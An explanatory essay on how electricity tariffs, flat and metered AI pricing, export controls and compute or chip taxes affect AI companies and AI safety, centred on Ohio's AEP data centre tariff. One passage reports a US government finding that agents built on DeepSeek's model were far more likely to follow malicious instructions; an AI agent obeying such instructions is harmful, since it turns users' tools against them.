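### Ohio's charges for data centres

Electricity prices offer some of the best evidence of how companies respond when they have to pay costs they might have shifted to others. A utility may build transmission lines for a data centre years before it opens. If it never opens, or uses less power than planned, other customers have to pay for the lines.

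In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered the electricity company AEP Ohio to create a separate tariff for data centres. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new projects of at least 25 megawatts (MW). A data centre operator must:

- pay for up to 85 percent of the capacity in its contract, even if it uses less
- sign up for eight years, plus an initial period of up to four years in which its demand builds up
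- pay three years of minimum charges if it leaves early, which it can do only after the fifth of the eight years
- pay the full cost of building its connection if it cancels the project, or delays it by more than a year, before service begins
- provide a guarantee or collateral worth half of its minimum charges, unless it has a strong credit rating and plenty of cash

A data centre that has a contract for 200 MW but uses only 100 MW now pays for 170 MW. Under the earlier minimum of 60 percent, a figure given by AEP Ohio's parent company, AEP, it would have paid for 120 MW. The collateral rule also favours established companies. A borrower with Anthropic's BB+ rating would have to provide collateral unless a stronger company backed it, while the richest technology companies would not.

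AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centres in March 2023 to study an expected 30,000 MW of extra demand, according to the law firm Vorys. After the utility's data centre tariff took effect, companies asked for formal studies of 36 sites needing 13,023 MW, AEP Ohio (2025) told its customers. By February 2026, companies had signed contracts for 5,642 MW, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). The utility credits the tariff with filtering out speculative projects.

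The fall from 30,000 to 5,642 MW overstates the effect of price. The president of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in the state's Supreme Court, said in a statement quoted in the Marietta Times that AEP had never used the 30,000 figure to plan for future demand. Many requests may have been speculative. More than half of the original capacity disappeared before the study stage, where the fee was at most $100,000. A company that seriously meant to spend billions on a data centre would not have dropped out over that fee, though some companies may have left because of the later charges or because they didn't control a site.

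The fall from 13,023 to 5,642 MW is better evidence because these companies had paid for a study. But they already knew the main terms of the tariff when they paid. Before they had to sign, AEP Ohio also told them that it could not serve any of the new sites until about the end of 2031, and that sites needing 4,353 MW would probably have to wait until 2033. Some companies may have left because of the delay rather than the price. Comparing the 2031 and 2033 groups would help separate the two reasons, since both groups faced the same tariff. If far more companies in the 2033 group dropped out, delay was probably an important reason.

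The tariff also didn't stop demand from growing elsewhere. AEP operates in 11 states, and the new demand it had under contract doubled to 56 gigawatts (GW) in the four months to February 2026, according to T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (2026). Most of the growth was in Texas, where contracts rose from 13 to about 36 GW. A tariff in one state can therefore reduce local demand while the industry as a whole keeps expanding, though these figures don't show that projects moved from Ohio to Texas. In May, AEP's chief executive still expected the company's total demand to nearly double by 2030, mainly because of data centres in Ohio and Texas, according to WYSU's *AEP expects to double total power needed by 2030* (2026).

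### Who pays for the power

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement behind the Ohio tariff and proposed an alternative that would have shifted more of the cost to households, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). The Counsel is not a neutral source, since it represents residential customers and had signed the settlement.

In March 2026, the same four companies signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), along with OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Signatories agree to build or buy enough new power for their data centres and to pay for the necessary grid upgrades, whether or not they use the electricity. By July, 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, had joined, according to *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026).

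Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* points out that the pledge has no means of enforcement. The White House also did not announce any independent audits or a method for calculating whether a company had paid enough. A tariff like Ohio's fills some of these gaps, because the utility measures each customer's demand and sends a bill.

Anthropic had promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, according to its *Covering electricity price increases*. It also promised to "estimate and cover" the effect of its demand on consumers' prices where it can't bring in enough new power, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic vows to protect consumers from rising electricity costs* (2026).

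The price effect could be a large part of the bill. Suppose a data centre adds 1 GW of steady demand to a region that uses 20 GW, and the price of power rises from $50 to $52 per megawatt-hour. The data centre pays about $455 million a year for its electricity, and everyone else pays an extra $350 million. Most of that extra money goes to power producers, so it is a transfer rather than a waste of resources, whereas an unused transmission line is a real loss whoever pays for it. The promise therefore covers more than an economist would normally call an externality, but it is hard to verify because nobody can observe what the price would have been without the data centre.

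In August 2026, Ohio's utilities commission ordered AEP Ohio to buy power separately for data centres that return to its default service, and to charge them the full cost, according to VW Independent's *PUCO issues customer protection order* (2026). Two state legislators have also proposed applying similar contract rules across Ohio. But the state still subsidises data centre equipment, including chips, by exempting it from sales tax. The exemption remains because the governor blocked an attempt to end it, according to WVXU's *Ohio House bill would extend data center tariff to rest of state* (2026).

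These measures are unlikely to change the price of compute much. Suppose a 1 GW data centre costs $40 billion, including chips, and the owner spreads this over five years, at $8 billion a year. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $610 million a year, or 7 percent of the total annual cost. If full-cost pricing raised the electricity bill by a fifth, compute would cost about 1.4 percent more. In the earlier example of Jensen and colleagues' model, this increase would change the developer's odds of avoiding disaster by less than half a percent in either direction. Full-cost electricity pricing can protect households and discourage speculative building, but its effect on AI safety would be almost impossible to detect.

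### Selling AI below cost

AI companies have sometimes charged customers less than it cost to serve them. In October 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had been losing an average of more than $20 a month per user on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant it sold for $10 a month. In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because people used it more than the company had expected.

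Both cases involved flat fees, under which extra use costs the customer nothing, so they don't show that developers lose money on paying customers in general. According to Gan, at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. If the same was true in the second quarter, when the company spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure, it spent at most about $1.5 billion on compute for customers who paid it roughly $11.5 billion, though some heavy users may still have been unprofitable.

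That revenue also had to cover staff, research and training. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter but a loss over the first half of the year, so its prices were close to covering its own costs. They did not necessarily cover the expected harm to other people.

### From flat plans to metered use

Companies have responded to heavy use by limiting it or charging for it. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, mainly because of demand for its coding tool. It said one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of its models, and that the limits would affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers.

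Cursor, a coding tool that runs on several companies' models, had changed its $20 monthly plan that June. Customers now received $20 worth of use at the model developers' prices instead of a fixed number of requests. Many complained about unexpected bills. The company apologised in July and offered refunds, but kept the link between price and use. Its annualised revenue passed $1 billion by November, about twice the June figure, so the complaints did not lead to a general loss of customers.

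These cases show that heavy users consume far more when extra use is free, but neither company appears to have published how much use fell after its pricing changed. Cursor's revenue is a poor measure of this change, because revenue from new customers can offset a fall in use by existing ones. A better test would compare the same customers' token use before and after their plan changed.

Even if metering reduces use, it could make AI use either safer or less safe. A customer who pays by the token has a reason to stop unattended agents that aren't doing anything useful, which leaves fewer opportunities for accidents. But the customer also has to pay for a second agent to check the first one's work, and if that seems too expensive, may keep the risky agent and drop the check. The same problem arises in Jensen and colleagues' model, where more expensive compute reduces both performance and safety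 work.

### Slower development and safety's share

There is less evidence that higher prices slow the development of frontier models. Ohio's tariff applies mostly to data centres that won't receive power for years, and companies can build elsewhere. American frontier developers also spent far more on compute as these charges came into force. Anthropic's compute spending quadrupled in the year to mid-2026.

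US export controls, which have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies since 2022, are perhaps the nearest thing to a test of very scarce compute. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the chip restrictions, not a lack of money. DeepSeek responded partly by finding ways to train models with less compute. Scarcity therefore probably slowed the company's work, but by less than the chip shortage alone would suggest.

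The Chinese case doesn't show how a shortage of compute affects safety. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models it tested. DeepSeek might have neglected safety because it was short of compute, but its customers, laws and priorities also differed from those of American developers, and the agency that tested its model belongs to a rival government.

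No study appears to show that a developer changed the share of its resources devoted to safety because the price of compute changed. Developers don't publish the figures needed to find out, and even with good figures over time, researchers would need separate measures of how safe the models were.

### Taxes on compute and chips

A government could raise the price of compute much more than an electricity tariff does, but some existing tax proposals have other aims. In May 2025, for example, Dario Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent on AI companies' revenue from the use of their models, to share the gains from AI with people who might lose their jobs. Such a "token tax" would mainly make AI more expensive for customers. It would not directly tax the compute used to train new models, so it might reduce use without slowing development, whereas a tax on chips would affect both.

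Even a tax equal to the cost a developer imposes on others might not make it more careful. The earlier developer, which bears a fifth of a possible $10 billion loss, spends $69 million on safety, and the expected harm to other people is about $400 million. A $400 million tax on its chips would make it pay the full expected cost of its activity. But the tax would stay the same if the developer spent more on safety, so it would still spend $69 million. The tax could make it train fewer models or leave the market. If the tax fell as the expected harm to others fell, the developer would spend the efficient $230 million.

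A government that can't measure risk that precisely might tax only the compute used for capability research. In the model's two-developer example, doubling the price of this compute lowers the probability of disaster from 9.8 to 8.8 percent if θ is 0.5 and to 7.6 percent if θ is 1.5. The tax works in both cases because it doesn't make safety work more expensive. But as with a safety quota, developers would have a reason to label capability research as safety work, so the government would need auditors who understand the research.

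Governments could also subsidise safe behaviour. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by The Anh Han and others, which finds that taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk under certain conditions. Taxes can also reduce innovation unnecessarily. Subsidies avoid that problem, but they cost public money and still require someone to judge which developers are safe.

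The revenue from a compute tax could matter more than its effect on prices. Gan notes that Charles Jones, who estimated how much society should spend on reducing AI risk, ends his 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on graphics processing units, the chips most often used for AI, should fund safety research. At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $22 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. If that spending didn't fall, a 5 percent tax on it would raise about $1.1 billion a year, slightly more than the earlier rough estimate of the company's annual spending on safety compute.

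In the simple version of Jensen and colleagues' model, with α and β at 0.5, a 5 percent cut in both kinds of work raises or lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by only about 1 percent, depending on θ. Doubling safety work raises the odds by 41 percent. The 41 percent figure depends on publicly funded research being as useful to the developer as its own, which is optimistic because outside researchers may not have access to its latest models. The developer might also cut its own safety budget if the government paid for similar work. Still, the comparison suggests judging a modest tax mostly by how the government spends the money.

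The design of the tax would affect who pays. A tax on new chips spares companies that already own many chips, so it could protect the leading developers from newer rivals. A developer with long-term, fixed-price contracts might not pay at first, because its suppliers would have to absorb the tax. Developers could also train models in countries without the tax. Taxing advanced chips when they are sold would make this harder, since very few companies design or manufacture them, but it would need the cooperation of the countries where those companies are based.

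Exemptions can remove the effect of a tax on compute for a country's own developers. In January 2026, for example, President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced AI chips but exempted chips imported for American data centres.
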